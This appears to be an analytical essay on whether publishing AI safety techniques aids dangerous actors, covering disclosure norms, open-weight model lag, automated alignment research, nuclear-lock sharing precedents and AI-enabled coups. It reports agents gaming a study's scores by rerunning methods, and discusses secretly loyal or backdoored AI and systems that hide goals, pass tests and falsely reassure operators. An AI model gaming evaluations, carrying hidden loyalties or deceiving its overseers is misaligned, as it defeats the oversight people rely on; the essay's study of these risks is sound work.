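The framework mainly covers deliberate attacks, but in an appendix Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending it to people who use a technology carelessly. In that case the fault is in the technology, so researchers can protect people by fixing it. A published safety technique may be such a fix.

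### Why software is a favourable case

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions, because it feared that people would mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. That year two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them complained that OpenAI had delayed for several months, when people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

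Shevlane and Dafoe think the disclosure of software flaws is a poor guide to the publication of AI research. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks, and many computers install the update automatically. Software flaws are also plentiful and usually easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find them without help.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks building by building.

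Many misuses of AI are more like the locks. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no update can change that. A detector might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security.

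Their examples are mostly tools that attackers use directly, such as text generators. A safety technique changes how a system behaves, so it has a better chance of being part of the defence. But software has become a less favourable case than it was in 2020. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public before users had received them, so attackers could use them to locate flaws that were still present in users' browsers.

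People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, who argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents. A critic in the same article calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

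### Three things a laboratory might release

Shevlane and Dafoe did not assess safety techniques one by one, but their questions give different answers for different releases.

A paper on an alignment method, such as a cheaper form of preference training, is most useful to developers who have a model and some skill but no leading researchers. A hostile government's best engineers might have invented the method themselves, while a small group might not know what to do with it. The paper helps defenders most when a developer wants a safer system and can apply the method directly. It offers little protection against someone who trains their own model to help with attacks. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on whether accidents or deliberate misuse are the greater danger, and on how many of the developers with some skill but no leading researchers want safer systems and how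 many intend misuse.

The second case is easier. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data is left with a collection of the text it removed. Most of that text may already be public, but the developer has found and sorted it, and a reader would need no knowledge of AI to benefit. Other developers could use the collection to improve their filters, but the filter itself or a private copy of the data would give them most of that benefit. Defences against disease can also be slow or impossible to produce, and Shevlane and Dafoe mention that some viruses have no vaccine. There is a strong case for publishing the filtering method and keeping the collection private.

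An output classifier, the separate model that blocks forbidden answers, is the closest of the three to ordinary software, because when outsiders find a weakness, the company can retrain the classifier and protect all its users at once. The design is of little use to most people who run their own models, since they can run them without a classifier, but a censor could use it to block answers.

People could use a released classifier to practise getting past it. The researchers who built Grover, a fake news generator, found a version of this problem. When they used their detector to remove the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. A company could publish how its classifier works and how often it fails without releasing the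 trained classifier.

### The argument against security by obscurity

Computer security specialists would approve of publishing the design. They use "security by obscurity" as a criticism of systems that rely on nobody knowing how they work. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should still be secure if the enemy obtained the system. Modern ciphers follow this principle, so the method can be public as long as the key is secret.

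Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. They argue that it gives designers false confidence and stops outsiders from finding their mistakes. For example, companies and governments used to publish data about people's film viewing or medical treatment after removing the names. Experts had doubts, but the practice changed only after researchers showed that they could identify people in the data.

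An alignment method could fail in the same way. If a developer keeps it secret, the only people who test it may be the developer's own staff, who want it to work. But publishing it does not guarantee that anyone else will test it. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

Kerckhoffs's principle also has an important limit here, because it concerns enemies who want to break into a system, while the barrier argument is largely about people who want to build or improve their own. Keeping a company's training method secret might slow down a government that wants to copy it, even if the method had no flaws.

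Hall and colleagues point out other differences between AI and computer security. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, whereas security engineers can usually separate a program's design from the data it handles. Publishing the measure a developer optimises can make it less useful, because people then find ways to raise their score without improving what it is meant to measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security to this problem, or to the fear that spreading a tool widely could threaten humanity's existence. Even in security, most specialists prefer disclosure in stages, with the developer hearing about a flaw before the public does.

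### Hardware and access to weights

Secrecy also achieves less if dangerous actors lack something more important than know-how. The main obstacle to training a leading model is hardware. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) estimates that the amount of computing used in training explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Chinese developers have found the best chips harder to get since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of them (Meinhardt, Nong et al., *Beyond DeepSeek*). Companies' budgets also differ. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026).

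Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a rough calculation puts the training run at about 4 million chip-hours and $8 million. Epoch's more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $92 million on the same assumptions. These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Many companies could afford the smaller one, but few individuals or terrorist groups could.

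Know-how can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Kimi K2.5 took less than a third as many operations to train as the original GPT-4 from 2023, but it scores about 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with about 126 for GPT-4. Some of the improvement presumably came from published research, though developers can also train their models on the answers of stronger ones. Mertens attributes 14–18% of differences in performance to the company that made the model, and finds that among smaller models some developers use computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. These findings support the third premise because they suggest that developers still have valuable secrets. But they cover all the know-how that goes into a capable model, and safety techniques may account for only a little of it.

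Most dangerous actors don't need to train a model, because they can download one. Epoch found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average lag is six months if the open model must score higher than the leading model. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not release all their best models.

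Their lag in computer hacking is similar or slightly longer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, and found it four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

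A safety margin of a few months may not last long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not necessarily test hacking, so Amodei may still have been right. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's products so profitable.

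Open-weight models also make access to powerful AI less dependent on published techniques. Developers usually train these models to follow instructions before releasing them. Anyone who downloads such a model gets the result of that training without reading any alignment papers, so withholding future papers would not make the model less obedient.

### Which barrier holds each actor back

Skilled staff and unwritten know-how are harder to measure than chips. A paper may leave out dozens of small judgements, such as when to stop a training run or which strange result to ignore. Even nuclear weapon safety has depended partly on knowledge that nobody wrote down. A team can get some of this know-how by hiring people who have done the work before. For an actor that already has enough chips, a lack of skilled staff and know-how is probably the next barrier, and a bigger one than lacking anything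 it could learn from a published safety technique.

The order of constraints is different for people who will never train a large model. They depend first on someone else's weights or a company's chatbot, and then on their own skill.

| Actor | Main barrier | Next barrier | Release that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with its own AI developers | Advanced chips, if other countries restrict them | Experienced staff | A new idea its own researchers would have missed |
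| A well-funded company behind the leaders | The cost of computing | Unwritten know-how | A detailed paper |
| A small group | Access to the weights of a strong enough model | Skill in adapting it | Working code and prepared data |
| An individual | Skill, and whatever the plan needs besides AI | Access to a strong enough model | A finished tool |

These cases are typical, but there are exceptions. An individual who works at a leading company has access that most states lack, a rich criminal group may be able to hire good engineers, and a state may also steal what it cannot develop. The well-funded company is probably the most likely to have the resources to use a paper on alignment while still lacking the know-how in it, so publication affects access by reckless actors more than access by terrorists.

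Access to powerful AI is improving fastest for individuals. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the leading models from at most a year earlier.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable wrongdoers. A state could perhaps reproduce any paper, but secrecy could still affect the many weaker actors. Judging by the table, secrecy about code, data and weights would affect them more than secrecy about ideas.

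### How long a secret would last

Even where know-how is the barrier, somebody else may rediscover it. Suppose five other teams each have a 20% chance per year of finding and publishing a method. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, within a year and 89% within two. If four of the five agree not to publish, the chance in the first year falls to 20%. One laboratory's secrecy may therefore achieve little, while the same policy across a whole field could delay publication for years.

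The agreement would deprive a hostile developer of everyone else's results, but the developer could still find the method in its own research. How much this matters depends on what kind of knowledge is kept secret. The Brown students reproduced GPT-2 within months, but they had OpenAI's paper to work from. Shevlane and Dafoe think many actors could turn a paper into a working model, but very few outside the research community could have had the original idea.

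### AI agents that look for alignment methods

This distinction may soon matter less, because AI systems have begun to do alignment research themselves. In an early example, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude study how weaker models could supervise stronger ones, and reported that the Claude agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

In a larger study published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and power-seeking. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and checked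 the scores, sharing their results as they went.

The researchers scored each method on three to five public tests by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 would have achieved 75% of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they had to improve the model on every test. They were not allowed to train on the test questions or have the small model copy a stronger one.

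Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human method after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the methods of six human researchers averaged 20%. But Claude's best method for deception performed only 20% better than the best human one.

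The humans were at a disadvantage because they could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already had some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised that version's score on a broad test of behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

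The methods had drawbacks that the headline results do not show. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability, but their check could miss a drop of around 10 percentage points. The models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, which would matter to an actor who wants an obedient system. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

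### What automated research would mean for secrecy

If agents can find these methods on request, the third premise becomes very hard to defend for faults like the ones in the study. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid their human participants $150. Five agents working the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the survey and about 75 hours of training on one chip for 150 attempts. A small group could afford this. A developer with harmful aims could also use its own tests to reward obedience where Chen and colleagues rewarded refusal.

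Some of the tools are already public. Anthropic released the software that organises the agents so that other developers could align their own models. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had released a similar system that March, described in *A3*. Anyone who uses such software still needs a strong model to run it. The owner of a closed model can refuse to serve a suspicious customer, but if open-weight models stay four to six months behind, that customer would not have to wait long for an open-weight model of the same strength.

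The agents relied heavily on published work. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same known technique, which trains a model on its own unflattering answers. When the researchers skipped the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. A new, unpublished idea might therefore stay out of the agents' reach for some time, though a small variation on a public idea probably would not. For deception, the best human and the best agent both trained the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure, and they drew on some of the same papers.

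The study covers only faults that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues do not claim that agents could solve problems where people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. They also warn that some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each attempt much slower to test. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Secrecy might last longest for methods that address these harder problems, but careful developers would also most need to share those methods.

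Cheap automated research would reduce both the benefit and the harm of publishing a method, since careful developers and dangerous actors could each ask AI agents for one. Careful developers would still need good tests. When the agents in the study had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to new situations. Publishing reliable tests might therefore do more for other people's safety than publishing another training method, although a developer with harmful aims could use many of the same tests to check whether its own system was reliable.

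## The precedent of sharing nuclear weapon locks with rival states

American engineers developed a lock that made a nuclear weapon useless to anyone without the code. In the early 1960s, the US government chose to explain the idea to the Soviet Union, its main enemy. People who want rival states to share AI safety techniques cite this as a precedent. Later American governments also had to decide whether to tell China, Pakistan and Russia how to keep nuclear weapons under control, with mixed results.

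### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, which its guards receive only when their superiors authorise the weapon's use. A thief or a rebellious officer could therefore have the weapon but be unable to set it off. The first PALs were simple combination locks. Later ones need longer codes and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe, some of which were held by allied forces with only a few American guards.

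An environmental sensing device protects against accidents. It keeps a weapon from arming until its sensors detect the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch or the long fall of a bomb. A warhead that slips off a crane does not meet those conditions. But the device would not stop a rogue officer from firing a missile in the normal way, so a weapon also needs a lock.

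A permissive action link (PAL) is similar to intent alignment because the weapon works for anyone who has the code, whatever their purpose. No lock or sensor prevents a government from using its own bomb to commit murder.

### Why a state might help its enemy

A Soviet officer acting alone could have started a war that neither government wanted, and Americans would have died in it. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to China and suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer to protect itself.

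The main worries about such help concern proliferation. It may encourage more states to build nuclear weapons. A government considering a bomb has to plan how to protect it from thieves, mutineers and fires, and the bomb becomes more attractive if the government expects a superpower to help with this. The help may also look like approval. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear states it recognises from helping anyone else to acquire nuclear weapons, and lawyers can disagree about whether providing a lock counts as such help.

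The other worry is that existing nuclear states may adopt riskier postures, a form of risk compensation. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, has remarked that keeping weapons disassembled is itself a way to prevent their unauthorised use. If the parts are in two buildings, a thief has to break into both. A government that trusts its locks may decide to assemble its weapons and send them to the front, where soldiers could fire them within minutes.

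### Four American decisions

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traced and compared four episodes in which the United States considered helping another nuclear state make its weapons safer or more secure. Ding argues that political will, meaning whether leaders think sharing is in their interest, is enough to explain the different outcomes only for simple technologies.

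An engineer can explain the idea of a combination lock in a conversation, but more complex technologies depend on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people pick up by working together. Passing it on requires long contact between the two countries' weapon scientists, and trust that neither side is using the contact to spy. A government may therefore be willing to share a complex technology but fail to do so.

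**The Soviet Union, 1961–63.** The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American devices in a public speech in Michigan. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, observe that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. RAND credits earlier contact between the two countries for the success of this case. Ding thinks it needed little such contact, which is more convincing because an official could describe the device in a public speech.

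**China, 1990–99.** By the 1990s PALs were much more sophisticated, and explaining one could have revealed something about the warhead around it. The Clinton administration did not share the technology with China for this reason, according to a 2007 report by David Sanger and William Broad in the *New York Times*. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, remembers the Chinese as latecomers to nuclear science and safety who were "eager to learn". Laboratories in the two countries began to work together on guarding nuclear material, but accusations of Chinese spying stopped this work at the end of the decade, before it reached anything as sensitive as locks.

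**Pakistan, 1998–2003.** Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials feared that terrorists might steal one. Sanger and Broad reported that the United States secretly gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Many government experts also wanted to offer PALs, but the administration decided that the law did not allow it. Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. According to RAND, they also expected that better control over launch would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The Pakistanis feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons.

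**Russia, 1994–2007.** After the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of American and Russian weapon laboratories began visiting each other. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange unclassified information about the safety and security of warheads, and their scientists then met and worked on joint projects for more than a decade. Ding finds that this long contact mattered because the technologies were more complex than the early locks and the scientists needed to trust each other to share them.

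Comparing the Soviet and Russian cases is useful because both involved weapon scientists from the same two countries. But Russia in the 1990s was also poor and on fairly good terms with the United States, which paid for much of the work. Four cases with a single donor are too few to separate the effect of trust from the effects of money and friendlier politics. They do show that willing officials were sometimes not enough, since many American experts wanted to help Pakistan but no locks changed hands.

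### Whether any recipient took more risks

None of the four cases shows that American help led a state to adopt a riskier posture. But China and Pakistan never received the locks, so those two cases can't be used to test the idea.

The Soviet Union did move to a more dangerous posture, from storing the warheads of its early missiles separately to having many missiles ready to fire within minutes by the 1970s. It had also fitted its own code locks by then, though it is hard to tell how much American advice contributed to them. The locks may have made Soviet leaders more comfortable with this change, but an explanation at least as good is that both superpowers feared losing their missiles in a surprise attack and were building new ones that they could launch quickly. When the exchanges of the 1990s began, Russia already had missiles on alert and was reducing its arsenal.

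Pakistan's later conduct counts partly against both sides of the debate. In 2011 it tested a short-range missile meant for nuclear use on the battlefield, where commanders would be under great pressure to fire early. The American refusal to share PALs had not prevented this. But Pakistani officials had said by then that they had developed their own code locks, so the case also fits the theory that locks encourage risk. It mainly suggests that the refusal had little effect on whether Pakistan acquired locks or adopted a riskier nuclear posture.

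### How far the comparison holds for AI

All four states had nuclear weapons before the United States considered helping them, and a lock does not make a weapon more powerful. An AI safety technique, however, may be part of what makes a system useful. Preference training, for example, made OpenAI's early models much easier to use. For an actor whose model ignores instructions, a technique that makes it follow them is more like a missile's guidance system than a lock. The comparison with locks works better for techniques that only restrict a system, such as output classifiers.

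The United States could also choose whom to help, and it worked with Russia for years while refusing to give PALs to Pakistan. A published paper, by contrast, is available to every government and criminal group at once. The Soviet case is a partial exception, since McNaughton spoke in public. Dangerous actors could do no harm with what he said, because a lock is useless to someone without a bomb, and only four countries had one in 1962. Many more people can use an AI safety technique, because they can apply it to open-weight models.

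Ding's finding about tacit knowledge weakens the barrier argument's second premise, that published techniques supply what dangerous actors lack. If a complex technique depends on know-how that nobody has written down, a paper will give a distant reader less than it seems to, and will also do less to make a careful rival safer. But AI researchers can release working code and training data with a paper, which anyone can copy, so the finding probably applies best to the small judgements made in training very large models.

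Publication is better than a private transfer in one respect. Pakistan distrusted American locks because it could not be sure what was inside them. Bucknall and colleagues describe the same problem for AI, where one partner could hide a backdoor in software that both use. A state that reads about a method and builds its own version has less reason to fear a backdoor, though it would still have to check any code it copied.

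### What rivals could share about AI

Some writers have called for a permissive action link for AI, meaning a control that would stop anyone from using a powerful system without proper authority. Such a lock might stop a rogue employee or a thief. It would be hard to build into the model itself, because anyone who has the weights can change them. Someone who steals a warhead, by contrast, has to get past a device designed to ruin the weapon if he tampers with it. A control in the computer chips, or in the procedures of the company that runs the model, might be harder to bypass. As with nuclear weapons, the lock would not restrain people who legitimately hold the unlock code.

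RAND likes the precedent but advises caution about sharing techniques with China. It warns that preference training can teach a model any ideology, and that interpretability can inspire more efficient architectures, which would especially help developers who cannot buy the best chips. It adds that a test of a model's hacking ability could help someone train that ability. RAND also worries that China might put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into military systems, where a failure could start a crisis.

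RAND partly accepts the argument that China's researchers would discover most of these methods anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. It therefore prefers talks on less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks, which abilities should count as too dangerous, and how companies should report accidents. The United States might learn from China about accident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND concedes that even these talks could encourage China to "drive faster", but they would reveal fewer technical secrets.

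RAND also wants American and Chinese experts to begin talking before they need each other's help, which Ding's findings support. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear danger, reports that strategic competition has derailed official cooperation between the two countries on nuclear security, but that specialists from both still met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026.

Bucknall and colleagues are more open to technical cooperation, provided that governments choose the subject carefully. They identify four dangers:

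- The joint work could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help one rival to catch up with the other.
- It could expose secrets, for example when researchers test what a model knows about biological weapons.
- It could give one side a chance to do deliberate harm, such as by planting a backdoor.

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety research against these dangers and found two that may be especially suitable. The first is verification, or checking that the other side is keeping its promises. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly developed methods for measuring each other's nuclear tests. The second is shared protocols, or common procedures for safety work. Neither area gives a developer much help in making a model obedient, so the barrier argument hardly applies to them. However, the study did not compare the benefits of the four areas,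 and an area could be safe to share because it achieves very little.

Bucknall and colleagues also found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most of the Americans' papers had no foreign co-author. Journals have already published much of the research that a government might hesitate to share.

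### The dialogue between the United States and China

Official talks have been slower. The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Trump's administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington.

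At the end of the visit, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

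This is close to the kind of cooperation that RAND recommended, since one country can report an accident without explaining how its models work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two sides to discuss technical cooperation.

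Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, went somewhat further on 10 November. He said both sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This could mean sharing safety techniques. General advice on when and how to test a model would probably reveal little, but sharing a detailed test of hacking ability would raise RAND's concern that someone could train a model on it.

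Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). By the end of November there was still no public sign of a formal session of the dialogue or a working incident channel.

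Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

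## Whether unreliable AI restrains small groups that seek to seize power

The fifth claim is that unreliable AI prevents a ruler, a company head or a faction from taking sole power, because the systems may ignore orders. Locks on nuclear weapons took the decision to use them away from soldiers and gave it to whoever held the codes. A ruler with AI systems that obeyed only him could take many more decisions away from many more people.

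### The people a ruler depends on

No ruler can arrest opponents, collect taxes and run power stations alone. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in the streets. But their forces never carried out the planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the argument that ordinary people keep some power even under a dictator, because armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

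This check often fails. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Plotters often win by making success look certain, which discourages resistance.

Suppose a plot needs five commanders, and each has an 80% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five go along is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and any of them could report the plot beforehand. Copies of one AI model are likely to respond alike to the same order, so a plot that used them would depend on something closer to a single decision. The plotter might also be able to test a copy in private, whereas sounding out a commander is dangerous.

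### How AI could replace them

Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could let a leader do without other people. One is AI that is openly loyal to him. For example, a head of state might insist during an international crisis that the army's new robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developer might then train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling which comes first. In a civil service, loyal AI would replace officials who can delay an order, refuse it or tell a journalist. This would be especially dangerous in bodies that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions.

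AI could also be secretly loyal, which Kwon and colleagues define in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* as advancing a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's summary of that paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty deliberately. A secretly loyal model might take one fixed action in response to one cue, or it might judge for itself when and how to help. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the head of an AI company who has already replaced his researchers with obedient AI. He could have that AI make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones until the armed forces bought one.

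The remaining danger is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They could build weapons without workers who might raise the alarm, or hack into automated weapons the army already owns. When Forethought published the paper, companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. All three dangers depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, and some plans would also need robots that can replace soldiers.

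### Where obedience enters the argument

These plans do not all need equally reliable AI.

| Route to power | What the AI must do | How unreliability could spoil the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Robot forces loyal to one leader | Carry out unlawful orders while people resist | Some units refuse or behave unpredictably |
| A hidden loyalty | Behave normally in tests, then act for one person | An early slip exposes the plot |
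| Taking over the army's automated weapons | Break into many systems at once and control them | A failed attempt warns the army |
| Building weapons in secret | Run research and factories without human staff | Delays and accidents attract attention |
| Political strategy, propaganda and legal advice | Give useful answers | The leader's staff notice a bad answer and ask again |

As with other kinds of misuse, unreliability matters least when AI only gives advice. An elected leader who removes the checks on his power one by one may therefore need AI that is little more obedient than current commercial chatbots, though he would still need many people to cooperate.

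Forethought argues that AI-enabled coups are a danger whether or not developers learn to align AI. A leader is less likely to attempt a coup with an obviously misaligned system, but could mistake a system that hides its own goals for an obedient one. The coup might then succeed for a while, until the system took power for itself.

Visible disobedience therefore restrains a would-be dictator much more than hidden disobedience does. If a published technique removed only the visible disobedience, it would encourage him to act, even though the system would be no safer. A technique that made the system truly obedient would let him keep the power he seized.

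AI disobedience is also a poor substitute for human disobedience. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd may be thinking of the law, his conscience or his own relatives, so his refusal tends to protect the crowd. A malfunctioning robot might fail to fire, but it might also fire without an order. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares misaligned AI in government agencies to human staff who misuse their access, and warns that policies on such insiders have not adapted to AI. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI might still face disloyalty, but it would not necessarily help the people he oppressed.

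### Power-seekers who already have the methods

Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Project leaders already control the developers, and a government may be able to give those developers orders. Such people can use unpublished methods, so withholding a paper from the public would do little to stop them.

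The head of an AI company who seeks to seize power may find his own staff a bigger obstacle than a lack of know-how. Forethought recommends safeguards that rely on those staff. Different teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several people would review the code. Staff would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that they could tell if someone later altered it. These safeguards can work even if the underlying safety techniques are public.

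A dictator whose country has only second-rate AI developers might still learn something useful from a published technique, and even a leading company's researchers can miss an idea that academics later publish.

Forethought also thinks many powerful people may be opportunists, who would seize power only if an easy chance came up. This is probably the best support for the fifth claim. An opportunist may do nothing while his AI systems are unpredictable but act once they seem dependable, even if he never looked for a way to control them. However, his own company could have developed the technique that makes them seem dependable, so keeping it secret from outsiders would not necessarily stop him.

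### Plotters who trust their AI too much

Fear that an AI will disobey restrains only those who recognise the danger. Suppose ten officials could each attempt a coup with AI that has a 40% chance of obeying. Their estimates range from 10% to 90%, and each would act if his estimate were above 80%. Most of them would hold back, but at least one would overestimate the chance enough to attempt a coup.

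Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, because a plotter can't ask his company's safety team whether the system will obey him during a coup. Forethought suggests that a head of state might instead ask an AI adviser whether the army's systems are loyal enough. If the adviser had hidden goals that a coup would serve, it might falsely reassure him.

Authoritarian organisations may be particularly bad at discovering such problems. In *Alignment to Evil*, the blogger tetraspace argues that alignment is a very precise technical problem, so a ruler who dismisses people for bringing bad news about it will fail to solve it. On this view, he would then lose control of a superintelligent system, which would stop the dictatorship but kill everyone.

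The blog post also gives a counterexample. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories failed to raise harvests, while geneticists lost their jobs. But he also employed competent nuclear physicists, who built him an atomic bomb. An authoritarian who hired for both loyalty and competence might similarly succeed at alignment.

The comparison with the bomb may greatly understate how long such a ruler could go on believing false good news. A bomb test has an obvious result that no frightened subordinate can disguise, but a deceptive AI system could pass every test its builders had thought of and still turn on them later.

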